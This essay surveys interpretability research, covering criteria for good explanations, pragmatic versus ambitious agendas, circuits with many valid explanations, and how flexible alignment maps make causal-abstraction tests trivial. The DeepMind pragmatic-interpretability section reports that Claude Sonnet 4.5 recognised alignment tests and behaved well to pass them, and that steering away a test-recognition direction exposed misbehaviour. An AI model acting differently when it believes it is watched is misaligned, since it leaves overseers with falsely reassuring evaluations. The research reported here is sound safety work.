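The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1935 that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" is not falsifiable, because no pattern of seasons would contradict it. Popper criticised the theories of Marx, Freud and Adler on the same grounds.

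Deutsch argued in 2011 that falsifiability isn't enough to make an explanation good, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt his example. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter visits the underworld each year. The myth is falsifiable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and the seasons in Australia show that it doesn't. But a storyteller could replace Demeter with another goddess and make the same predictions. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for half of the year, and changing the tilt in this explanation would change its predictions.

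Their formal version gives each explanation a score, where k is its complexity:

$$hv(E)=\log \mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E)$$

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves its score. If k and the logarithm are measured in bits, this score is essentially the negative of ARC's total surprise. ARC looks for the explanation with the lowest total surprise, whereas an explanation that is hard to vary only has to score at least as well as similar explanations. A poor explanation can therefore be hard to vary if every better one requires a large change.

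The formula also doesn't clearly separate the myth from the astronomical explanation. Replacing Demeter with another goddess leaves the score about the same, so the myth is easy to vary only if ties count against it. But if ties count, the astronomical explanation is easy to vary too, because replacing "tilted" with "inclined" doesn't change its score either. The formula would need to define which edits change the meaning and not just the words.

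A related test, from the philosopher Samuel Schindler, is whether an addition made to rescue an explanation is ad hoc. An addition is ad hoc if it accounts for the awkward data but there is no other reason to believe it. For example, a researcher might ablate a supposedly essential head, see no effect, and claim that another head took over. Wang and colleagues identified such backup heads in the IOI circuit, so the claim wasn't ad hoc there. Without such evidence, researchers could use the same claim to defend almost any proposed circuit after a failed ablation.

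### A complete record of the calculation

The full trace of any network's calculation on a given input is an explanation that takes no research to find. For the small XOR network and the input (1, 1), the trace is h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1, and y = 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. It meets all four conditions for a mechanistic explanation and also proves that the output is 0. For a language model, the trace behind a single word would contain billions of calculations.

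Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that the trace is fully accurate, precise, consistent and falsifiable, but that it fails on simplicity, unification, general laws and the prediction of anything new. Requiring falsifiability does little to exclude this kind of explanation, because although the trace could in principle contain a wrong number, someone who copies every number from the network takes no risk of being wrong.

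They also judge the trace easy to vary, because small changes to individual weights usually don't affect performance. If the −2 in the small network became −1.9, the output for (1, 1) would be 0.1, which still counts as 0. Their judgement is right if the explanation only has to account for the network's answers. If it has to account for the exact activations, any change to the numbers makes it false, so the trace is very hard to vary.

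### How current methods rate

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a rubric to rate four methods on each virtue. The simplest is clustering, which groups similar inputs and treats the network's output on a typical member as its output for the whole group. It gives falsifiable explanations, which researchers can make as simple as they like by using fewer clusters, but it doesn't identify causes.

Sparse autoencoders do well on falsifiability, but their explanations may be easy to vary. Some features help to reconstruct the activations but barely affect the network's output, so researchers could change them without contradicting the network's behaviour. Researchers also tend to enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. In earlier work, Ayonrinde and others scored autoencoders by the number of bits their descriptions take, which discourages needless enlargement but doesn't guarantee that the features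 matter to the output.

Circuit explanations do well on accuracy and falsifiability but badly on unification and general laws. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time, even when two tasks share components, and have few principles for predicting which circuits a new network will contain. In the model of explanation that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948, an explanation is a deduction with at least one general law among its premises. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, whereas "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" could be true only by coincidence. Most circuit findings are closer to the second statement, because they describe one network without explaining why others should be similar. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming beetles without learning how they evolved.

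They see compact proofs as a promising approach because they measure accuracy and simplicity directly.

These ratings are judgements about methods, so a researcher can't use them to decide which of two circuits to believe. Some virtues also overlap. Precision is the sum of power and unification, so a method that does well on precision can be credited twice for the same thing. Virtues can also conflict, as when the shorter proofs about max-of-K guaranteed less accuracy. The framework has no rule for how much accuracy a simpler proof may give up, and simplicity can't decide between two equally simple explanations.

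A long list of virtues can be too permissive if people choose which ones to emphasise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of conspiracy theories, which can connect a very large number of facts through hidden causes. Someone who valued unification most would find these theories impressive, even though they need a complicated story to explain away contrary evidence.

### Useful for a task

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team went further and made usefulness the main test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that the team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, objective tasks that stand in for a real goal such as making advanced AI safe. A proxy task is suitable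 only if success on it would convince the team that it was closer to the goal. Nanda and colleagues also recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and inventing new ones only after those have failed.

The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 per cent of the company's existing alignment tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. According to Nanda, this simple technique worked better than more complex methods.

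This result did not require a full account of how the model recognises tests. But before treating 8 per cent as the model's true rate of misbehaviour, researchers need to know that subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size doesn't also make it misbehave.

Nanda and colleagues' own work on sparse autoencoders is a stronger argument for proxy tasks. They spent much of 2024 on it, and measured progress mainly by how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't say what a better score allowed anyone to do. They learned more when they tried the autoencoders on tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not.

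An empty explanation is less likely to pass if the method is compared with simpler tools, because the method then has to help people do better than they could without it. But a useful explanation can still be false, like the random highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system.

### Fixes that nobody understands

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply by a researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal of full understanding. Its main objection is that a fix may suddenly stop working if nobody knows why it works. Software repairs made by changing settings until the problem goes away are often brittle for this reason. This matters more if future AI systems differ greatly from current ones. For example, subtracting a direction from Claude's activations may fail on a later model that recognises tests in some other way, and the test results could again be falsely reassuring.

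The author also argues that ambitious research can measure its progress, using demanding tests such as full causal scrubbing. But every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. This creates a bad incentive, because papers that use stricter tests will report less impressive results.

As evidence of progress, the author cites networks with mostly zero weights, in which about six neurons and attention channels can explain a behaviour roughly as complex as the IOI task. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the IOI task has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. The comparison favours the newer work because its researchers trained a network specifically to be easy to interpret.

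One commenter thought no one could fully understand a large model, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The commenter added that people who settle for a reasonably robust answer are already close to the pragmatic view.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, another critique, argues that judging research by a downstream metric favours whatever beats the baselines, which may not be what gives understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post similarly said that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be useful for. Interpretability has a few such cases. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for a different kind of language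 model. These successes don't show how often open-ended research produces nothing useful, though. DeepMind's team does not rule out such research, but advises limiting the time spent on it and checking the results on a proxy task.

### The doctor and the masculine article

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, also want explanations to be useful, for example in fixing faults or anticipating failures. But they argue that explanations can do this reliably only if they meet scientific standards, which means being falsifiable, reproducible (repeating the analysis finds the same mechanism, even when conditions change somewhat) and predictive of what happens in new conditions.

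Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The English sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender, but Spanish requires one, and the model outputs the masculine "el doctor". Suppose a single neuron causes this output, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could then represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias. If it represents "male", the neuron is doing what translation into Spanish requires.

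Ordinary sentences from the training data can't separate the two readings, however many of them researchers test. They need sentences in which profession and gender come apart:

| Sentence | If the neuron represents "doctor" | If it represents "male" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor is a man | Active | Active |
| The teacher is a man | Inactive | Active |
| The doctor is a woman | Active | Inactive |

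Lee and colleagues' additional sentence, "The doctor is the man", fits both readings, so it wouldn't show which is right. Their general point still holds, because both readings are falsifiable and both keep passing tests on data like the training data. An engineer who chose the wrong reading might remove the neuron to correct a bias and damage the translation of sentences about men.

Something similar happens with real models. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers had used chat data to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to carry over to web text. They also report that intervening on a feature often affects several behaviours at once, and that the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one.

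Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on whether they are falsifiable, predictive and reproducible, and none meets all three standards. Concept bottleneck models, which must predict concepts chosen by experts before giving an answer, are rated falsifiable but not predictive. Probing, which trains a classifier to read information from activations, is rated reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and attention maps fail all three. Lee and colleagues don't give a scoring rule for these ratings, and they leave out circuits and causal abstraction.

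### From evidence to mechanism

The doctor example also shows a gap between what an experiment establishes and what researchers conclude from it. Hu and colleagues argue that the field has many tools for observing networks but no general rules for getting from an observation to a claim about a mechanism. They propose principles that separate the steps:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
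|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read a variable from the activations | The information is there | Whether the network uses it |
| Changing a component changes the behaviour | The component matters | What the component does |
| Interventions come out as one proposed role predicts, and not as its rivals predict | The component has that role | How it works together with other components |
| Disturbing several components shows how they depend on each other | The mechanism has a certain organisation | Whether it stays the same in other conditions or networks |

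Every step also depends on how the researchers chose to measure it, as the many scores for the IOI circuit showed. The unit of explanation is also a hypothesis, so a researcher who finds a neuron with a clear pattern should check whether the other neurons also carry the information before attributing the mechanism to that neuron.

Hu and colleagues take several of their examples from neuroscience, where researchers met the same problems earlier. When experimenters briefly silence one brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, but the song recovers after they destroy the region permanently. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions too, so its immediate effect doesn't show what the silenced region does by itself.

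A study of mice shows how a second experiment can answer a question the first leaves open. While a mouse waits to move, a motor area in each half of its brain holds activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both sides, it did not return before the waiting period ended. So each side can keep the plan on its own and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side could not have shown this, just as ablating one name mover head doesn't reveal its backups.

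The principles set no standard for how much evidence is enough at any step, so a researcher could follow all of them with weak tests. They are more useful for catching claims that go beyond their evidence, and they can also help researchers find the level at which a claim holds. For example, separately trained sparse autoencoders may differ in their individual features even when the larger subspaces those features occupy are much the same. A claim about one feature may then be true of only one autoencoder, even though a broader claim about the subspace holds for all of them.

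## Can one network have many incompatible explanations?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a small network to show how rival explanations can pass the same test. The network receives one bit, X, and has two internal paths, A and B, that each copy X. It outputs 1 if A or B is 1, so its output always equals X. If a researcher sets B to zero, A alone still gives the right output for both values of X, and B does the same if the researcher sets A to zero. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are therefore all perfectly faithful.

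A researcher who prefers the smallest circuit can rule out {A, B}, but must still choose between {A} and {B}. Swapping the labels A and B leaves the network unchanged, so neither simplicity nor any other preference that doesn't depend on the labels can favour one path over the other.

The researcher can learn more by setting one path to a chosen value and checking the output. A circuit that leaves out a path implies that changing the path will have no effect. Here are the outputs for X = 0 and X = 1, in that order:

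| Intervention | Network | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Set A to 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Only {A, B} gets every row right. Preferring small circuits did harm here because it excluded the only circuit that predicts the results of the interventions. The single paths also fail Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion for circuits.

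The explanations {A} and {B} are incompatible only if each is supposed to include everything that matters. If each is only supposed to identify a path that is enough to produce the behaviour, both are correct. But someone who wants to switch the behaviour off needs to know about both paths, because B would still produce it if only A were disabled.

### Counting explanations in tiny networks

Méloux and colleagues looked for incompatible explanations in networks small enough to enumerate the candidates. They tested two strategies that researchers use. In "where-then-what", the researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its neurons compute. In "what-then-where", the researcher starts with an algorithm and searches for parts of the network whose states match its variables. Two explanations counted as incompatible if they involved different algorithms, or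 the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The behaviour and the criteria stayed the same throughout, so the conflicts did not come from asking different questions.

Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR:

| Strategy | What they counted | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Where-then-what | Circuits that gave every answer correctly | 85 |
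| Where-then-what | Interpretations of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543 |
| What-then-where | Algorithms, out of two tested | 2 |
| What-then-where | Ways of matching either algorithm to the network with an IIA of 100 per cent | 159 |

The two algorithms computed XOR as "at least one, but not both" and as "a without b, or b without a". The XOR network with two hidden units follows only the first algorithm, but both fitted this larger network.

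A single circuit here has about 536 interpretations on average, because a neuron's activations can be read in several ways. Suppose a neuron in the first layer has activations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). If anything above 0.25 counts as a 1, the neuron computes OR. With a threshold of 0.5 it copies the first bit, and with 0.75 it computes AND. If each of six neurons had three possible readings, there would be 3⁶ = 729 combinations, though some readings are ruled out because no logic gate then fits the neurons in the next layer.

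The number of circuits isn't very surprising either. This network has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to keep some and remove the rest, although many of these leave no path from input to output. Checking their outputs on four inputs can only sort them into 16 groups, one for each function of two bits, so it would be quite a coincidence if only one circuit computed XOR. The 159 matches are more worrying because they also passed a test with interventions.

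Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. The circuit figures are undercounts, because the search covered only circuits that omitted more than 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match for an algorithm.

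Training networks to compute more logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell up to four gates, then levelled off. Méloux and colleagues had expected the decrease, because a network with more tasks has fewer neurons available for each. Language models are far larger than these toy networks but also do far more, so we can't tell from these results whether they have more or fewer explanations per behaviour.

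A somewhat larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, also had many valid circuits. Its first layers were too big to search, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209. Combining any of these with all of the first layers gives a valid circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 too. Most of these would be large, because they include all of the first layers.

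### What would make an explanation unique

The surviving explanations already had perfect scores, so more data would not have helped Méloux and colleagues choose between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore distinguishes this problem from statistical error, which more data reduces. The paper also distinguishes it from cases where every available explanation fits badly and cases where researchers measure the wrong quantity.

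The framework defines an interpretability task by three choices: a set of questions about the network, with a weight for each; a class of admissible explanations, such as circuits; and a measure of error. The error of an explanation e is then

$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D\bigl(q(N),\,q(e)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here μ is the weighting of the questions, q(N) is the network's answer to question q, q(e) is the explanation's answer, and D measures the difference between the two answers. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error.

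In the two-path network, suppose both inputs are equally likely and D is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. If we ask only what the network outputs normally, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have an error of 0, so the task is not identifiable. If we instead weight the five rows of the table equally, {A} and {B} each have an error of 0.2 while {A, B} still has 0, so {A, B} is the single best candidate.

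Several familiar standards fit this scheme, which makes it easier to see what each leaves out:

| Standard | Questions | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | What information can a reader recover from the activations? | Linear classifiers | Wrong classifications |
| Circuit faithfulness | What does the network output when everything outside the circuit is ablated? | Subsets of the network | Difference in output probabilities |
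| IIA | What does the network output after an interchange intervention? | Ways of matching an algorithm to the network | Wrong predictions |

IIA equals one minus the error L if every interchange intervention has the same weight. So an IIA of 100 per cent means that an explanation has the lowest possible error, but not that it is the only one that does. Researchers who report a single perfect match leave out whether other explanations also score perfectly, which is the most important part of the result under this framework.

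A researcher can also get a unique winner too easily. If the admissible class contains only one circuit, that circuit wins, however bad it is. The framework allows such choices but requires researchers to state them, so that readers can treat a short list of candidates as an assumption and not a finding. Researchers are also expected to report the winner's remaining error, which would show if none of the candidates was good.

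When some admissible explanation answers every question perfectly, dropping questions cannot narrow the choice to a single explanation. Every explanation that answers the full list perfectly also answers the shorter list perfectly, and other explanations may now do so too.

### Two reasons for having too many explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why too many explanations can succeed at the same task. One is underspecification, where many different models fit the same data and the data don't show which of them would also fit other data. It mainly affects methods that predict from observations, such as probes, feature attributions and sparse autoencoders. The usual remedy is to admit fewer explanations, for example by limiting a probe's size or requiring a circuit to be small.

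The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms and any one of them is enough to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects methods that intervene on the network, such as ablation and circuit discovery. The remedy is to test further, usually with more targeted interventions.

Limiting circuit size and intervening on the network fix different problems. In the two-path network, a size limit excludes the correct explanation, while setting a path to 1 identifies it. A researcher who knows only that several circuits pass can't tell which problem to fix. It makes sense to try both remedies, starting with interventions because, unlike a size limit, they cannot rule out a correct explanation.

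Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity will solve the problem. In their networks, choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation. They think causal abstraction may help, because the full theory requires an explanation to account for all the network's states. In practice, IIA tests only the states that the explanation mentions.

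### Whether uniqueness matters

One response is to report every explanation that passes, instead of whichever one the method happened to return. For the two-path network, with only its normal outputs as evidence, researchers would report that either path is enough, which is honest and useful. A list of 910,000 interpretations would not be useful, so researchers would have to summarise what the interpretations have in common. Keeping only the shared components can fail. {A} and {B} share none, so this would leave an empty circuit.

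Another reply is that explanations are tools, so we shouldn't expect one explanation to suit every purpose. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and mention a dispute about interventions that may work by activating normally dormant pathways in the network. Critics said the resulting explanations misrepresented the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanations still let people predict and control the network, which was the goal. Méloux and colleagues think stating the goal resolves the dispute.

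That works when two researchers have different goals, but it doesn't explain the 85 circuits and 159 matches, which all came from a single goal. It does suggest that some of the differences may not matter. Someone who only wants a smaller network that copies its input can keep either path and discard the other, but an auditor who wants to be sure that the behaviour is gone has to account for both.

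Some researchers are realists about mechanisms, meaning they think a network implements a particular algorithm regardless of what people find useful. A realist can accept all these results, since failing to identify an algorithm doesn't show that there isn't one. The two-path network has a definite structure, and {A} is wrong as a complete description of it. But a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so non-identifiability is, if anything, a bigger problem for realists than for people who only want a useful explanation.

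Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Having both may be less troubling than having many explanations of one network, because physicists can translate either version into the other and use whichever is convenient. Nobody has shown that the thousands of interpretations of an XOR network can be translated into each other this way, and "this neuron computes OR" and "this neuron computes AND" don't seem likely to be translatable.

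### Different circuits, perhaps the same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied real language models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave the models a sequence of words followed by a target word, ten unrelated words, and the same sequence again. The models then had to produce the target word. This copying task is a longer version of the A-B-A pattern that induction circuits handle.

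The researchers kept the task the same and changed only how common the words were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. They tested five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For each model in each of these five conditions, they drew three separate sets of prompts and searched for a circuit on each set, which gave 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, removes a connection if replacing its activation with one from a corrupted prompt hardly changes the output.

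The first two columns of figures below show the overlap between two circuits, which is the proportion of all the connections in either circuit that appear in both. For the last column, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that the search found for only one condition and added them to those common to all five conditions. They then compared how much accuracy rose on the other conditions with how much it rose on the condition the added connections came from.

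| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain elsewhere, relative to own condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Circuits for rare and common words differ, and the difference between the two overlap columns is too consistent to be chance. But repeating the search with new prompts from the same band changes the circuit almost as much as switching between rare and common words does. The connections that looked specific to rare words also help with common words nearly as much as with rare ones. Someone who saw only the circuits might therefore wrongly conclude that the model copies rare words by a special mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization.

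Repeated searches also found different circuits that worked equally well. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three searches for the same band. When the researchers tested a circuit on the prompts from another search, its accuracy changed by no more than about 2 per cent.

These results also show that a set of circuits is better summarised by the connections found in most of them than by those found in all of them. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy. In every model except the smallest, keeping the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap in accuracy. Keeping only the connections common to all five fails here, as in the two-path network, because different searches keep different routes.

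The result depends partly on the ablation method. Under the original method, the extra connections helped slightly more in their own condition, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. With zero ablation, this advantage was at most 1.2 points, but the larger models could hardly do the task, so there was little left to measure. With mean ablation, the largest model's gain in other conditions fell to 66 per cent of the gain in the connections' own condition, although the difference was not statistically significant.

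How strictly researchers test circuits also affects how different the circuits seem. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. For the connections common to all five conditions, this looser test gave accuracy 22 to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the selected connections. It can therefore make even a very incomplete circuit look nearly faithful.

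### How strong the case for one mechanism is

If a search always found interchangeable circuits, finding them would not be evidence that a network has a single mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a table it had memorised. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used attention heads for the copying rule and MLPs for the table rule. In these models, the circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

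This control shows that the method can detect separate mechanisms when they compute different things, but not that it can do so when they compute the same thing. A circuit using one algorithm for XOR would succeed on every input that a circuit using the other algorithm can handle. In the two-path network, no such test can distinguish {A} from {B}, although they have no components in common.

They also swapped the models' internal states between prompts with rare words and prompts with common ones. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94 per cent of the time. Most networks would probably do well on this test whatever their mechanism, because it swaps the entire state at the last position, late in the network. In three of the five models, the best results came from the last layer, where the answer is almost or completely settled.

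A second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun earlier in the sentence, gave similar results. Connections specific to one band helped on other bands 94 to 99 per cent as much as on their own band. So circuits that look different often do the same job, and a difference between two circuits is poor evidence that the network has two mechanisms. It is less certain that the circuits do the job in the same way.

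Part of the disagreement with Méloux and colleagues is about what counts as a different explanation. They treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, while Bayat Makou and colleagues treat circuits that are interchangeable as one mechanism. The *Dead Salmons* framework allows either choice, because researchers may declare that certain differences don't matter, but they must do so in advance. Otherwise, they could call any two explanations equivalent as soon as both had passed.

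### Measuring what an intervention rules out

In practice, it matters which interventions rule out competing explanations of large models, and how many they rule out. For each kind of explanation, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests reporting which candidates remain after a standard set of questions, the smallest set of extra questions that would leave only one, and how much data it would take to answer those extra questions.

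In a tiny network, researchers can do this by counting. They could start with the 85 XOR circuits, add interventions on single neurons and then on pairs, and count the circuits that remain after each step. An intervention that halves the list provides one bit of information, so researchers could compare different kinds of intervention by the number of bits they provide. Narrowing 85 candidates to one takes about 6.4 bits, and narrowing 910,000 to one takes about 20.

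Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can collect a sample by repeating the search. They could then take two circuits that both pass and ablate, in the full network, the connections found only in the first, then those found only in the second, then both sets:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The behaviour survives each ablation, but not both together | The network has two routes, and either is enough |
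| The behaviour survives even when both sets are gone | Neither set is necessary, and there may be a third route |
| The behaviour fails after one of the ablations | The other circuit's good score depended on how the researchers tested it |

Bayat Makou and colleagues say that only targeted ablation of several circuits could show that the model itself contains redundant mechanisms. Such redundancy could explain their existing results, but so could the search having many small circuits to choose from, and the results fit both explanations equally well.

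Such experiments could require a lot of computing. Finding the 75 circuits for the copying task took about 736 hours on graphics processors. If a backup takes over only when two other components fail, ablating components one at a time will not reveal it. With 100 components, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and a backup may be active on only some inputs. Researchers therefore need some idea of where the redundancy is before they can choose the right interventions.

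A sample of circuits also gives only a minimum for the number of explanations. If every search returns much the same circuit, the network may have one mechanism, or the search method may be biased towards one route. Using several methods would help to distinguish these possibilities. On the copying task, a gradient-based method selected quite different connections from ACDC, with an overlap of 0.28 to 0.60 for circuits of the same size, but its circuits were much less accurate. A fair comparison would use only circuits that pass the same test, and would include the interventions on which they give different results.

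## Can one explanation fit any network?

Méloux and colleagues fitted two different algorithms to one XOR network. Sutter and colleagues instead asked how many networks a single algorithm can fit. They proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, the algorithm fits every network that meets five assumptions. Under these conditions, a perfect match gives no information about how the network works.

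In this setting, the alignment map converts the internal state at each layer into a new set of numbers and back. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own subset of these numbers. To intervene on a variable, the researcher converts the states for the base and source inputs, copies that variable's numbers from the source to the base, converts the result back, and lets the network continue. The simplest useful alignment map is a rotation.

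### The five assumptions

| Assumption | What it means | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | Someone could in principle list all the inputs, as with texts or digital images. | Inputs that can be any real numbers |
| Distinct states | No two inputs leave the same internal state at any layer. | Layers that discard information |
| Reachable outputs | At every layer, some state would make the network give each possible answer. | Language models with words they can never output |
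| Enough room | The network has a number for each variable, in the right order, and a spare one in every layer. | Very small networks |
| Task solved | The network gives the right answer to every input. | Untrained networks |

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost certainly gives different inputs different internal states. They also ran a small trained network on 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated the test ten times, and never found two inputs with the same state.

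In the small XOR network with two hidden units, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden state. No map from that state can tell the two inputs apart, so the recipe "a without b, or b without a" cannot fit the network perfectly. Larger networks usually keep the information that this one discards, which removes this obstacle to a perfect fit.

The last assumption makes the theorem narrower than the claim that "any algorithm fits any network". The algorithm must also solve the task, so its outputs already match the network's when there are no interventions. The theorem shows that a map can make them match under every interchange intervention too. Interventions were supposed to provide a test that comparing outputs alone could not.

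### How the map does the work

Suppose a wider network computes XOR and has a different internal state for each of the four inputs. A researcher claims that it first computes P, which is true when a is on and b is off, and then outputs 1 if P is true or if b is on and a is off. The map translates each state into two numbers, one for P and one for everything else.

Now let each of these numbers identify the whole input: 1 for (0, 0), 2 for (0, 1), 3 for (1, 0) and 4 for (1, 1). Anyone who sees the first number can look up the input and work out P, even if the network never computed P.

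To swap P, the researcher takes the first number from the source and the second from the base. With (1, 0) as the source and (0, 1) as the base, this gives the pair (3, 2). No ordinary run produces that pair, so the researcher is free to choose which state it translates back into. The algorithm's answer is 1 here, so the researcher picks a state that makes the network answer 1. These are all the answers the algorithm requires:

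| P taken from | Base 0, 0 | Base 0, 1 | Base 1, 0 | Base 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the diagonal from top left to bottom right, the source and the base are the same, so the network runs normally and must give the correct answer. The researcher can choose the other twelve answers in 2¹² = 4,096 ways, and each choice matches some algorithm for XOR, even if it is one that stores the whole input as its variable. A suitable map exists for each of the 4,096 choices, so an IIA of 100 per cent rules out none of them.

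The general proof does the same thing layer by layer, for a list of inputs that may be infinite. There are more real numbers than items on any list, so each input can always have its own number and each new combination can have an unused state.

A rotation has much less freedom. In a layer of 16 units, it has 120 adjustable angles, however many inputs there are. Once the researcher sets them, these angles fix where every combination ends up, and the network's own weights determine the answer.

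### Random networks that pass

The theorem shows only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps by training. They compared rotations with reversible neural networks, whose size they could vary.

They started with the hierarchical equality task, which compares two pairs of objects. Using rotations on a trained three-layer network, they got a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first two, as earlier researchers had. This difference seemed to show where the network keeps the results of the two comparisons. But with the non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the difference disappeared. On networks with random weights, the largest maps reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in the first layer, although a useless alignment can score about 50 per cent on this task.

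For the IOI task, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. ("Anna and Tom arrived, and Tom gave the letter to" is ABBA, so the answer is the first name.) With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. It also fitted the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, though less well than before training. They suggest that the states of these small models bunch together late in training, which makes them harder for a map to separate.

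They also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | How well it fitted the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer non-linear | Nearly perfectly at every step, including before training |
| Four-layer non-linear | Similarly well, apart from a dip at step 1,000 |
| One- or two-layer non-linear | Perfectly, but only later in training |
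| Rotation | Nearly perfectly at the end of training, roughly following the model's own accuracy |

The theorem doesn't cover the random networks, because they can't do the task. The XOR table suggests why they pass anyway. A network that fails the task gets answers wrong on the diagonal, but the map can supply the right answers everywhere else. The diagonal makes up a quarter of the table when there are four inputs, but only 0.1 per cent when there are 1,000.

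An easy precaution is to check that a network can do a task before trying to explain how. This check would have excluded the random networks and the two smallest trained models. But it doesn't help with the case the theorem does cover, where the network solves the task by a different algorithm from the one the researcher has in mind.

### What the theorem does not guarantee

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

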